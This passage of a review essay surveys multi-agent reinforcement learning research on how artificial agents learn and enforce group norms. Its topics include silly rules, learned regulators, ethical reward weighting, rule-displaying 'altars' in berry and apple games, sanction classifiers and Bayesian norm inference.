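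The simulations support this when punishers lose little by signalling that they will punish. After a shock that left members of sound groups unsure whether the rules would be enforced, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules survived 250 time steps, keeping 50 of their 100 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors lost most of their members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was also an advantage because members lose by staying in a group with so few punishers.

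The model also shows when a punisher loses more points by signalling than it gains from group membership. With 60% punishers, a victim in an important interaction expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. Each member is the victim half the time, so membership is worth 0.1 points per important interaction. If each signal uses 0.02 points and nine silly interactions accompany each important one, a punisher loses 0.2 points to gain 0.1. It breaks even when four in five interactions are silly. In simulations with signals at 0.02 points, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. At 0.0005 points per signal, ten signals use only 0.005 points, so a group can sustain many silly rules. But if members are already confident about enforcement, they learn little from the silly rules, and signalling wastes points even when it uses very few.

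The two arguments differ on how long a silly rule stays useful. If the rule gives agents practice at punishing, it stops being useful once they can punish well, whereas if it serves as evidence, it becomes useful again whenever something shakes the members' confidence in one another. Neither study tests the other's mechanism, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix in advance who punishes, and the agents in Köster and colleagues' study cannot leave.

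Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers of AI systems that a system that treats all enforced rules as equally important will compromise equally on all of them when it cannot obey them all, although it should give up the silly ones first. An agent in the berry game that has not worked out the effect of the poison is in this position, because both taboos bring it the same 35-point penalty. Benchmark designers value silly rules because a model cannot know them beforehand, as in *Reading the Room* (2026) and *NormGym* (2026).

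### Letting a regulator set the rule

In the berry game, the designers fixed the taboos before training. In *A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework*, a master's thesis at the University of São Paulo, Cheang (2023) has another learning agent choose what to forbid. This regulator is outside the group and has no use for the resource.

Five agents take turns drawing on a common stock, which grows back fastest when it holds 25,000 units, half its capacity. An agent can take up to 1,500 units per turn. The regulator periodically sets a limit l on what an agent may take per turn, and a multiplier λ for the fine. An agent that takes c units, exceeding the limit, is fined (λ + 1) times the excess and keeps l − λ(c − l). If the limit is 400 and λ is 1, an agent that takes 600 is fined 400 and keeps 200. Whenever λ is above zero, exceeding the limit leaves an agent with less than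 taking exactly the limit would.

The agents can see the limit and the multiplier. The environment detects every violation and collects the fine. Cheang designed the system for situations where agents cannot be allowed to punish one another, such as self-driving cars on a road. The regulator's reward grows with the group's total consumption.

Cheang ran each case ten times:

| How often the regulator acts | Total consumption per episode | After fines |
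|---|---|---|
| Never (no regulator) | 21,252 | 21,252 |
| Every 500 steps | 271,586 | 259,227 |
| Every 200 steps | 378,015 | 311,340 |
| Every 100 steps | 512,459 | 453,683 |
| Every 50 steps | 609,520 | 537,525 |

Without a regulator, the agents consumed little more than the average starting stock of 20,000 units. A stock held at 25,000 units grows by 3,750 per round of five turns, so the group could sustainably consume 750,000 units over an episode of 1,000 steps. With a regulator that acted every 100 steps, it consumed about two-thirds of that. This regulator learned to lower the limit when the stock ran down and raise it when the stock recovered.

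The results were unstable, however. When the regulator acted every 50 steps, consumption later fell by about a third, which Cheang attributes to a fault in training. The agents also tended to consume around the limit, sometimes above it, although they would have done better to stay just below it.

Letting the regulator choose the fine brought no clear benefit. With the multiplier fixed at its maximum of 3, the group consumed 531,076 units and kept 524,033 after fines. This was somewhat more than when the regulator set both numbers, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. With the multiplier fixed at 0.5, the group consumed only 324,032 units. A weak fine gives the agents little signal to learn from, even if it is large enough in principle to make every violation unprofitable.

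Cheang's regulator finds a good number for a rule whose form the designer has already chosen. It could not have discovered that the group needed a limit on consumption. Its reward depends only on the total, not on how the agents share what they take.

### Starting from a stated value

Designers can also state a value and have an algorithm work out how strongly to reward it. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this for beneficence, which here means helping everyone in the group survive.

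In the game, five agents gather apples for 500 steps, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple on 85% of attempts and inefficient ones on 15%, so the inefficient ones survive only if others put apples in a shared donation box. An agent's individual reward adds 1 point for each apple it gathers and subtracts 1 for each apple it donates and each step it spends with fewer than 40 apples. A separate ethical reward adds 0.7 points for donating a surplus apple and subtracts 1 for taking an apple from the box when the agent already has enough.

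The algorithm first trains reference agents that give the ethical reward strict priority and pursue their individual reward only where the two do not conflict. It then searches for the smallest weight w at which agents that maximise *individual reward + w × ethical reward* behave about as ethically as the reference agents. The search starts with weights from 0 to 10 and repeatedly halves the range, training a new set of agents at each step.

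If only immediate rewards are counted, donating gives a net gain when 0.7w exceeds 1, which requires a weight w above 1.43. The search found a weight of 1.72 when four of the five agents were efficient, and 2.5 when only two were efficient and had to provide for the other three. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual rewards with hardly any ethical gain.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues then trained fresh agents on the combined rewards, using a different learning algorithm. All five agents survived in 98% of episodes with four efficient agents and in 100% with two, compared with 66% and 10% when the ethical reward had no weight. The method required seven training runs for each version of the game.

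This method needs no beam or punishers, because the designer rewards each agent directly for doing the right thing. But the agents get no practice at finding out what a group expects. An agent that has learned to donate apples this way has no particular reason to notice that another group forbids donating them.

### Does the designer already have the answer?

An objection to all these designs is that the designer has solved the problem before training begins. Köster and colleagues knew that pink berries were poisonous, so they could have taken 35 points from any agent that ate one. The penalty would then have been immediate and reliable from the first episode, without any agent first having to learn to punish. The group would have lost 35 points per violation instead of 20, because no punisher would have gained 15, but the agents would probably have stopped eating pink berries much sooner.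 This would probably have been a better way to keep eight agents away from one kind of berry.

They wanted to explain human societies, which have no such designer. Many peoples who live on maize soak it in an alkaline solution. This prevents long-term damage to their health, though they often don't know why it helps. A group can benefit from enforcing a practice like this even if none of its members could justify it.

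A designer of artificial agents can know the aim without knowing the best rules. A designer who knew about the poison would probably have banned only the pink berry, which was the worse choice in the middle of training. Kumar and Saito (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed language-model agents in a grid world and scored each society from 0 to 1 on its productivity, survival and level of conflict. Telling the agents to be "helpful, harmless, honest" produced a score of 0.249. Rules written by Claude 4.5 Opus, a model since superseded, scored only 0.332, even though the model had the exact details of the scoring. Kumar and Saito therefore used an automated search to evolve better rules. The results of such a search can be very specific. In one set that *Internal vs. External* (2026) prints in full, a top-priority rule requires agents to deposit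 any resource their team needs before they move or gather again.

This reply shifts the objection to the score, which somebody still had to define. Cheang had to decide that total consumption was the goal, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues had to decide what a donated apple was worth. Outside a simulation, people often disagree about these things.

The best reply is that the rules used in training are exercises. A flight instructor who simulates an engine failure knows which engine has failed, but the exercise still helps prepare the pupil to diagnose failures that nobody has planned. Similarly, a designer can choose the rule in every training world and still aim to produce an agent that copes with rules the designer has never heard of.

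*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports the general idea with a mathematical model of an agent that must balance its task against rules of conduct. The designer usually cannot know in advance how often people will reward each. The paper proves that an agent that keeps adjusting to experience eventually reaches the balance that the people around it reward. But if the agent later trains in a setting that rewards only finishing the task, it gradually unlearns its good conduct, though more slowly the more experience with people it has had. This is a reason to build in the few rules that must never lapse.

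The reply succeeds only if the skill transfers to new rules, which the berry experiment did not test. Each population lived under the same rules throughout its training, so its agents could simply learn to avoid pink berries. The tests in the empty room changed the surroundings but kept the same berries and marks. If the designers moved the taboo from pink berries to blue ones after training, the agents would probably still punish well, because a marked agent would look the same as before. But because the rule is hidden, each agent could learn to avoid blue berries only by eating them and getting zapped, perhaps many times.

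## Displaying the rule at a place on the map

According to the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, even an ideal learner must incur some penalties to discover a hidden rule. An agent that can look up the rule first avoids most of these penalties. Trivedi and colleagues therefore moved the hidden-rule design of Köster and colleagues into the berry-planting game and added a place where agents can see the rule.

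### How the altar works

The altar is a three-by-three block of squares at the centre of the map, and it shows the berry colour that everyone should plant. Each agent has a memory slot, an extra part of its input that is empty at first. When the agent steps onto the altar, the altar's picture fills the slot, so the agent can still see the colour after it walks away. Agents don't have to visit the altar, and at the start of training they have no way of knowing that the picture is related to punishment.

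In the experiment, the altar showed red, the favourite colour of eight of the sixteen agents. Any agent that isn't red counts as a violator, whether it last planted another colour or has turned grey from eating without planting.

A zap that hits another agent costs the shooter 10 points, but the shooter gets 20 back if the target is a violator:

| Target of the zap | Agent that fires | Target | Both together |
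|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Red agent | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Nobody (a blank zap) | 0 | – | 0 |

The hidden-rule condition has the same payoffs and no altar. The third condition is the free sanctioning described earlier, which has no rule.

The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. An agent acts for a while under its current policy. For each action it took, PPO estimates the advantage A, which is how much better things went than the agent expected in that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. A few lucky results could distort the policy badly, so PPO limits the size of each change. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average of

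min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. Suppose an agent zapped its grey neighbours 10% of the time and did better than expected. PPO raises that probability, but it gains nothing in the same round of training from pushing it above 12%.

Each of the sixteen agents learned independently, so it treated the other fifteen as part of a changing environment. Episodes lasted 2,000 steps, and training ran for 400 rounds of 32,000 steps each, or about 12.8 million steps in total. The agents' networks were small, with fully connected layers of 64 and 256 units. These networks have no memory of their own because their output depends only on the current input, so an agent could remember the altar only through the slot.

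### When punishing and complying pay

Suppose a fraction p of the agents within range are violators. An agent that zaps without regard to colour earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points per hit, which is positive only if p is above one half. For example, it gains 5 points per hit on average when three-quarters of the agents within range are violators, and loses 9 when one in twenty are.

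Early in training, agents plant roughly at random. About a third of those that have just planted are red, and all the grey ones are violators, so at least two-thirds of the possible targets are violators. Zapping regardless of colour therefore earns more than 3 points a hit, whereas in the poison-berry game it lost points at this stage, so the berry planters get plenty of practice from the beginning. As red spreads, zapping regardless of colour starts to lose points, and an agent must either learn to tell red from the other colours or stop zapping.

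Designers can move this threshold by changing the reward. With a penalty of 10 per zap and a reward of b, blind zapping brings a net gain when bp is more than 10. A reward of 40 would make it worthwhile whenever more than a quarter of the targets were violators, so agents could keep zapping blindly for much longer. A reward of 12 would raise the threshold to five-sixths, so agents would have little to gain while they were still learning to aim.

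An agent benefits from complying when it avoids more in penalties than it loses in berries. Suppose an agent that never plants eats 50 points' worth of berries in an episode, and planting its share would take a tenth of its time, losing it 5 points. If each hit takes away 10 points, and a violator takes v hits per episode while a red agent takes r, then planting red is better when 10(v − r) is more than 5. One extra hit per episode for violators is enough. But if the others aim so badly that a violator takes 3 hits and a red agent 2.6, planting saves only 4 points and the free-rider scores higher. As in the poison-berry game, agents will comply only once others can punish competently.

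The payoffs also discourage revenge. If a red agent zaps a violator and the violator zaps it back, the violator has lost 20 points and the red agent has broken even. However, the published rules don't stop an agent from hitting the same violator repeatedly, and each further hit earns the shooter as much as five of its favourite berries. A grey agent stays grey until it plants, whereas in the poison-berry game a successful zap removes the target's mark.

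### What happened in the berry game

Agents with an altar did best, and agents without any rule did worst:

| | Free sanctioning | Hidden rule | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| Field midway through an episode, after training | No colour takes over | Over 95% one colour | Over 95% one colour |
| Correct zaps | (No rule) | Agents largely stop zapping | Rise over training |
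| Incorrect zaps | (No rule) | Fall | Fall |
| Free-riders and planters of other colours | (No rule) | Several remain | Few remain |

Trivedi and colleagues also compared maps of the field after 50, 100, 200 and 400 rounds of training. Each time, the altar group's field was closer to a monoculture than the hidden-rule group's. By round 400, most agents in the altar group had stopped free-riding and planting other colours, which was not true of the hidden-rule group.

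The researchers left the rewards and costs of punishing out of the returns, which count only the berries an agent ate, minus 10 points for each hit it took. The designers award the points for a correct zap, and those points don't represent any food. If two groups ate the same number of berries but one made 40 correct zaps, counting those points would give its punishers an extra 400. It would also favour the two conditions with a rule over free sanctioning, where a zap earns nothing.

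This measure subtracts the points that targets lose when hit, which puts the altar group at a disadvantage. A group that makes 40 more correct zaps starts 400 points behind and has to make up the difference by eating berries. But the measure also favours the altar group, because it leaves out the 10 points the shooter loses with each zap. If the 20-point rewards had to come out of the group's own berries, each correct zap would reduce its total by 20 points, and a group that punished a lot could lose its lead.

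A field that is 95% red ripens only 5% more slowly than one that is entirely red, and both groups had passed that level by the middle of an episode. The altar group therefore probably gained its lead in berries earlier, by reaching that level sooner.

Trivedi and colleagues find the rise in correct zaps more interesting than the fall in incorrect ones. Once the field is nearly all red, agents are likely to stop planting, and continued punishment prevents this. Still, it is odd for correct zaps to keep rising while compliance rises, since hits in the poison-berry game declined as offenders became rare.

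The explanation may be that some honest planters have turned grey because an almost uniform field leaves them little to plant. Anyone who zaps one of these planters earns 10 points, so some of the "correct" zaps may have hit agents that had done their share. The experimenters could check this by counting how many targets still had a berry of the wrong colour within reach.

The hidden-rule agents left several violators on their map, although zapping each one would have earned 10 points. They may have missed these points because PPO learns only from actions that the agent still takes. If most of an agent's neighbours turned red before it had learned to tell the colours apart, most of its zaps would have lost points. It would then have zapped others less and less, until it hardly ever received the reward for zapping a grey one.

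### Did the agents read the altar?

Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that seeing the altar helped agents connect the rule with the rewards for zapping. But the altar always showed red, so an agent could learn from its rewards alone to zap anyone who wasn't red, and visiting the altar would have taught it nothing more. The paper also doesn't report how often agents visited the altar. The agents did better in a world with an altar, but the experiment can't show that they did so because they consulted it.

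Another possible explanation is chance. Trivedi and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each condition, and they report no statistical test. This matters more than usual because small differences could lead two groups in identical worlds to different outcomes. Punishment continues if enough agents learn to recognise violators before violators become rare, and otherwise it fades.

Agents might also have used the slot as a clock, a cue that hidden-rule agents lacked. The slot is empty at the start of an episode and full later on if the agent has wandered across the centre. Over the same period, the field changes from mixed colours to nearly all red. An agent without any other memory could learn to plant while the slot is empty and to eat and punish once it is full.

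The altar may instead have helped as a landmark, in which case any picture would have worked as well. A distinctive block in the middle of the map could make it easier for agents to find their way. It could also bring them together, giving them more chances to practise zapping.

A blank altar would test the last two possibilities together. It would keep the block and the slot but show a meaningless pattern. If the altar group kept its lead, the colour was not responsible for it. After training, the experimenters could also turn off learning, make the altar green and change the payoffs to match. Agents that read the altar would start zapping red neighbours, while agents that had memorised red would keep zapping green ones and lose 10 points each time. The trained agents would almost certainly fail this test, since they had never seen an altar of another colour.

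Training with a blue altar would also be informative. No agent prefers blue, so a blue field could hardly result from the agents' own tastes, whereas half of them already had a reason to like a red field.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison than the altar and hidden-rule worlds, which have identical payoffs but differ in the landmark and the slot as well as in what the agents can know. In the study, four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system caps every request at 30 units in both conditions. The agents can see the cap in only one condition, so any difference in their behaviour must come from that information. The study looks in particular at whether agents that need less than 30 units drift towards the cap, which would mean that the displayed limit had become a target.

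For the altar, an equivalent test would change the approved colour from one episode to the next. Every agent would have a slot, containing the right colour in one condition and a meaningless picture in the other. Knowing the rule would then help an agent considerably. If half of the other agents comply, an agent that can't tell which ones do gains nothing on average by zapping everyone it meets. An agent that knows the colour can zap only the violators and gain 10 points from each, an average of 5 points per encounter. At the ripening rates in Vinitsky and colleagues' version of the game, an agent would lose about half a berry by making a 20-step detour to the altar.

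The hidden-rule agents in such a test should also have a working memory, because an agent with one could discover the approved colour by experiment. If it zaps a red agent and loses 10 points, red is the approved colour. If it gains 10, it can try a green agent next. The first penalty identifies the approved colour, so the agent never needs to take more than one. An altar that displays one colour out of three therefore helps a competent agent with a memory very little.

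An altar would save much more if the rule had many independent parts. If a group might punish any of twenty kinds of behaviour, an agent without an altar would have to test each one separately and could be penalised for many of them, while a single visit to an altar could reveal which ones are punished. Hadfield said in her 2025 talk that she suspects fitting into a group is too hard without such infrastructure, especially when the group has many silly rules. She described the experiments on this as work in progress.

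### An altar that changes

A later experiment, described in the slides of Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues' 2024 tutorial *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, removed the main weakness of the berry game. Seven agents pick apples, worth 1 point each, in a version of Perolat and colleagues' apple game. As in the original, agents can strip a patch permanently. The map has six patches, two in each of three zones coloured red, blue and green.

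Only one zone is open for harvesting at any time. The environment chooses it at random, with a probability proportional to the number of apples in each zone, and chooses again when the number of apples in the open zone falls below a set level. The altar takes on the colour of the open zone. If all three zones are too depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire, which means that nobody may harvest anywhere.

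The shooter again loses 10 points for each zap and gains 20 if the target was harvesting in the wrong place. The target loses no points but leaves the game for 25 steps. The hidden-rule condition has the same rewards and the same changes to the open zone, but no altar.

Here an agent that has just read the altar knows which zone is open, while an agent without an altar has to guess from how many apples each zone holds. Suppose the zones hold 60, 30 and 10 apples when the environment chooses which one to open. An agent harvesting in the fullest zone has a 40% chance of being in the wrong place, so zapping it loses 2 points on average. In the emptiest zone the chance is 90%, and a zap earns 8 points on average. A hidden-rule agent could therefore do fairly well by punishing agents that pick where apples are scarce. But apple counts become a less reliable guide over time, because the agents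 keep picking in the open zone until it is nearly empty.

The shooter also gains while the zapped rival is absent. If that gain is worth one apple, zapping raises the shooter's expected reward once the chance of a violation exceeds 45%, instead of 50%.

The altar group had a significantly higher collective return, depleted the apples significantly less, and made significantly more correct zaps and fewer incorrect ones. Its agents also learned to visit the altar consistently. This is much better evidence than the berry game provides, because the rule changed during the episode. A fixed habit of punishing one colour could not have worked, and the agents had to keep going back to the altar.

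However, the agents may have gone back to the altar to find apples rather than to learn what the others might punish. When the altar changes colour, it usually indicates a zone with plenty of apples. If agents see only part of the map, as is usual in these games, this is useful even to an agent that never punishes or fears punishment. The experimenters could rule this out by opening a zone at random, regardless of how many apples it holds. An agent would then have no reason to look at the altar except to learn what the others might punish.

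The lower depletion could also have two causes. Agents may have obeyed the rotation, or the punishers may have kept more of them out of the game. In the earlier apple game, removing agents was enough for the trees to recover, although nobody was following a rule. Counting how often agents harvested in a closed zone would distinguish these causes. If the return includes the rewards for zapping, which the berry experiment left out, part of the altar group's higher return comes from its larger number of correct zaps.

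### Transfer as a prediction

Neither experiment tests transfer, though *Altared Environments* proposes that agents which learn to read an altar "will adapt and train quickly when transferred to new environments". Hadfield and colleagues leave open whether agents can learn to punish whatever is on the altar, instead of learning to punish those who eat, say, blue berries. Their slides outline a test in which agents train with an altar in the poison-berry game and then move to the apple game, where the altar works the same way, but they give no result. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists finding and querying such institutions among the abilities that developers still have to build into AI agents.

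The changing altar is only a partial test of whether agents understand that it shows the rule. An agent could have memorised a separate response to each of the four displays (three colours and a fire), because it saw each one many times if all of them came up regularly in training. Adding a purple zone and a matching display after training would show whether the agent had done this or had learned that the altar shows the rule. Moving the altar to a corner would show whether agents look for it or have only learned the way to one spot.

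No published experiment appears to have moved an altar or included two that conflict. Trivedi and colleagues name conflicting and unreliable institutions as subjects for future work. The closest work is *Normative Modules* (2024), in which language-model agents must learn which of several institutions is the right one.

The payoffs of the berry game suggest roughly how reliable an altar would have to be to be useful. Suppose the approved colour changes at random, the altar shows the right one with probability q, and the colours of the other agents reveal nothing about the rule. A target that has the colour on the altar is a violator with probability 1 − q, so zapping it earns reward on average when q is below one half. A target of another colour is a violator with probability (1 + q)/2, so zapping it always earns reward on average. An agent should therefore zap everyone unless the altar is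 right more than half the time. An altar that was right 40% of the time would be better than a random guess among three colours, but agents would have no reason to visit it.

An altar can predict rewards without having authority. In Hadfield's account, an institution has authority only because everyone knows that everyone else will consult it before punishing. *Normative Modules* expresses this as an equilibrium: as long as the others punish according to the institution, no agent gains by following its own judgement. In both altar experiments, the designers' rewards take the place of this mutual expectation. An agent in the berry game gets its 20 points for zapping a violator even if the other fifteen ignore the altar, so it can learn that the altar predicts its rewards without learning anything about what the others will do. If the designers rewarded a correct zap only when several agents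 had punished the same violator, each agent's reward would depend on whether the others followed the altar too.

According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the argument that institutions vary less than norms also applies to signs of disapproval. The conventions for which words and gestures count as sanctions are more general than any particular norm, but they still differ between groups. One group may laugh nervously where another complains or gossips. The paper gives the example of the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit community in northern Canada. She misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, and her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. An agent whose only experience of sanctions is a beam that takes away points could miss early warnings in the same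 way.

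## Learning the rule from other agents' behaviour and punishments

The agents in the hidden-rule worlds learned from their own penalties and rewards. In a group without an altar, an agent can also learn from other agents. Some researchers have built agents that learn from the punishments other agents hand out, and others have built agents that learn from ordinary conduct, such as leaving an apple on the tree.

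### A classifier trained on the group's punishments

In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, the designers don't choose a rule for the agents. Each agent learns to predict whom the group zaps and gets a small internal reward for zapping the same kinds of target.

The design assumes that all sanctions are public. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever it is able to fire its beam and another agent is within range. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these opportunities across the map, including what the agent that could fire saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a shared database in which self-driving cars log every honk. The agents don't have to reveal their rewards or policies, which companies might want to keep secret. People could also take part, since human drivers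 can honk too.

Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes the picture c seen by the agent with the beam and outputs Ψ(c), the estimated probability that it will fire. Training reduces the average loss over M opportunities,

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))],

where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier puts the probability at 0.7, the loss is 0.36 when the agent fires and 1.20 when it holds fire.

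Zaps are much rarer than non-zaps, so a classifier trained on the raw record could achieve a low loss by always predicting no zap. The researchers therefore draw 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps from each batch of experience and give the two samples equal total weight. This weighting largely determines what the classifier treats as disapproved.

Suppose the record holds 1,000 opportunities, 250 with a grey target and 750 with a red one. Agents zap 6% of the grey targets and 2% of the red ones, so they zap each colour 15 times. Half of the zapped targets are then grey, but only 24% of the spared ones are. A well-trained classifier outputs 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.24), or about 0.67, for a grey target and 0.40 for a red one. Its output exceeds 0.5 for any kind of target that agents zap more often than average, even if they usually spare it.

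The classifier's output then sets the internal reward:

| Action | Internal reward | In the berry game |
|---|---|---|
| Zap a target with Ψ of at least 0.5 | +α | +0.2 |
| Zap a target with Ψ below 0.5 | −β | −0.4 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

In the example, an agent gains a fifth of the reward for an ordinary berry by zapping a grey neighbour and loses twice that amount by zapping a red one. Zapping neighbours regardless of colour brings a net gain only if the classifier labels more than two-thirds of the targets as disapproved of. The agent's policy also receives the classifier's output as an input, so the agent doesn't have to learn separately whom the group disapproves of.

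As in the altar experiments, the designers supply the motive to punish, but here the group's own early behaviour determines what to punish.

### How a group settles on a rule

At the start of training, agents act almost at random, and by chance they zap some kinds of target slightly more than others. The classifiers turn this difference into a rule. In the example above, a gap of four percentage points was enough for every agent to be rewarded for zapping grey neighbours and sparing red ones. Once the agents respond to that reward, the gap widens and the classifiers' task becomes easier. Agents also learn to avoid the behaviour that gets them zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

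In 20 runs of the berry game with the classifier, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. In ten runs of the cleaning game, agents with the classifier concentrated more on one kind of pollution than ordinary learners did, and again earned more. They also zapped more in that game, so their higher return didn't come from avoiding penalties.

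In the berry game, the total hardly changed, but free-riders and agents that planted the second most common colour became more likely to be zapped relative to those that planted the most common one. Most of the learning happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, nearly all the groups changed little, though one fell back into free-riding.

The bandwagon effect doesn't favour good rules over bad ones. If a group happens to plant a lot of blue berries early on and punish free-riders, its classifiers learn to approve of planting blue. Several groups ended up with mostly blue fields, although no agent prefers blue. An all-blue field gives each agent 3 points, which is still much better than an evenly split field, but an all-red or all-green field would give the group 50% more in total.

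The ripening rule makes it hard to change a blue field to another colour, even if nobody punishes the attempt. If some agents start turning the field red, berries of both colours ripen more slowly while it is mixed. When a third of the plants are red, an agent that prefers red gets only 2 points instead of 3, and it doesn't get back to 3 until two-thirds are red. An agent that prefers green gets less than 3 until the whole field is red. Other agents would also zap the first ones to plant red.

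Vinitsky and colleagues regard such outcomes as true to human life, but these outcomes are a serious drawback for anyone who wants to deploy the agents. The researchers acknowledge that in some games the method might produce only harmful norms.

The classifier also can't distinguish zapping that enforces a rule from zapping out of self-interest, because it only receives information about who zapped whom. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest pattern it learns may be as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. If so, the internal reward would at first encourage every agent to drive off its rivals. The later shift towards zapping free-riders and planters of rival colours suggests that most groups got past this stage, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

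### What the method depends on

The researchers changed one part of the design at a time in the cleaning game and ran each version ten times:

| Change | Effect on the group's return |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises sharply at first, then falls away |
| Each classifier learns only from sanctions its own agent observes | Higher than for ordinary learners, but lower than with public sanctions |
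| α and β are both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower, but still higher than for ordinary learners |

In the standard version, the classifier stops learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish why this is necessary but suggest two explanations. Once free-riding becomes rare, the classifier may forget how to recognise it, and free-riding can return. Or agents may keep zapping cooperators by accident, and the classifier may learn from this to classify cooperation as punishable.

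The equal weighting of zaps and non-zaps probably makes the second problem worse. If everyone cleans the same kind of pollution, the few remaining zaps all hit cooperators but still carry half the weight in training. The classifier will then mark cooperators as not ok if they happen to get zapped more than average, as those standing near an apple might.

Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also stops the agent from learning new norms. An agent that has learned to punish others for cleaning one kind of pollution would keep trying to punish them, even in a group that cleans that kind. The classifier can therefore help a group settle on a rule, but in its present form it would be of little use to an agent joining a group with a different rule.

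When sanctions were private and each agent saw only a fraction of them, the agents still did better than ordinary learners. This is encouraging, because a complete public record of sanctions may be hard to obtain outside a simulation.

The third change is harder to interpret because it altered two things at once. It made the penalty for a wrong zap equal to the reward for a correct one, and it made both smaller than the value of an apple. An agent could therefore gain by zapping an innocent rival if this won it an extra apple. Either alteration could have caused the small drop in return.

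### Inferring rules from what others leave undone

The classifier can learn only if some agents punish others, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn rules without seeing any punishment. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up something it would normally want, the observer infers that a norm may be the reason.

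In their game, apples grow back more slowly as a river gets dirtier. Parts of the map are marked as one agent's territory, and an agent's appearance shows its role as a cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". The researchers give each agent a list of 68 candidate norms, which includes prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and obligations, such as the cleaner's duty to clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. Many of the norms are pointless, including a ban on moving while facing north. A learner starts by giving each norm a 5% probability of being in force, and in the main experiment it obeys any norm that reaches 95%.

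After each action by another agent, the learner updates every candidate norm ν separately by Bayes' rule:

P(ν | action) ∝ P(action | ν) × P(ν).

To find P(action | ν), it works out the value Q that each available action would have for the other agent if ν were in force. It assumes that the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q).

Suppose an agent stands beside an apple on someone else's territory and can either take it or walk on. An apple is worth 1 point and breaking a norm costs 1 point. Counting only immediate rewards:

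| | Value of taking the apple | Value of walking on | Probability of walking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Norm against taking it | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the agent walks on, the odds that the norm exists are multiplied by 0.50/0.27, or 1.86. The learner's belief rises from 5% to about 9%, and passes 95% after ten such observations. If the agent takes the apple instead, the odds are multiplied by 0.50/0.73, or 0.68, so one violation cancels only part of the increase from one case of restraint.

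### How fast newcomers learn

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan placed one learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms, and ran the game 13 times for 300 steps. The learner picked up most of the norms in that time, whereas trial-and-error learners need millions of steps. But it also came to believe in many norms that nobody was following:

| Steps elapsed | Real norms that the learner had found | Share of its believed norms that were real |
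|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, about two-thirds of the norms it believed in were false. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 94% were.

Some of these errors came from coincidences. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving was then forbidden. Other errors were near-duplicates of real norms. An agent that must clean the river when it is 30% dirty will also clean it at 40%, and because the learner judges each candidate norm separately, it accepts both versions. These duplicates do little harm, but a false ban on moving could leave the agent standing still.

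The learner also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were obliged to pay the cleaners, but had to catch up with them first and often failed to. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only 40% on average. It couldn't distinguish an agent that was failing to meet an obligation from one that had no obligation.

The comparison with trial-and-error learners favours the Bayesian agent, which starts with far more knowledge. It can see the whole map, has a reasonably accurate model of how the world works, and knows what the other agents want. Most importantly, its list of possible norms already includes the true ones. It could never learn a rule that its designers had left off the list, such as a ban on blue berries when the list covers only apples and rivers.

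The designers also build in the motive to comply, since each agent counts a loss of one point whenever it breaks a norm it believes in. This removes the free-rider problem by assumption. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that machines often need no further motive because designers can make them want to comply, though they accept that sanctions matter when other agents have different designers. They suggest that a sanction gives both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it, and that their framework could measure these two effects separately.

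### When members are replaced, and when nobody knows the rule

A norm that exists only in a group's behaviour can disappear when the group's members leave. To test this, one experiment used six agents with limited lifespans, two in each role. Three experienced agents started the norms off. Whenever an agent died, a newborn took over its role and gave every norm a 5% probability.

Even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, the population kept its prohibition on picking apples where few remained. The prohibition applied to everyone, so a newborn could learn it from five others. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, although newcomers in the earlier experiment had needed only 300 steps to learn most of their obligations. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a newborn had only one other agent to learn it from.

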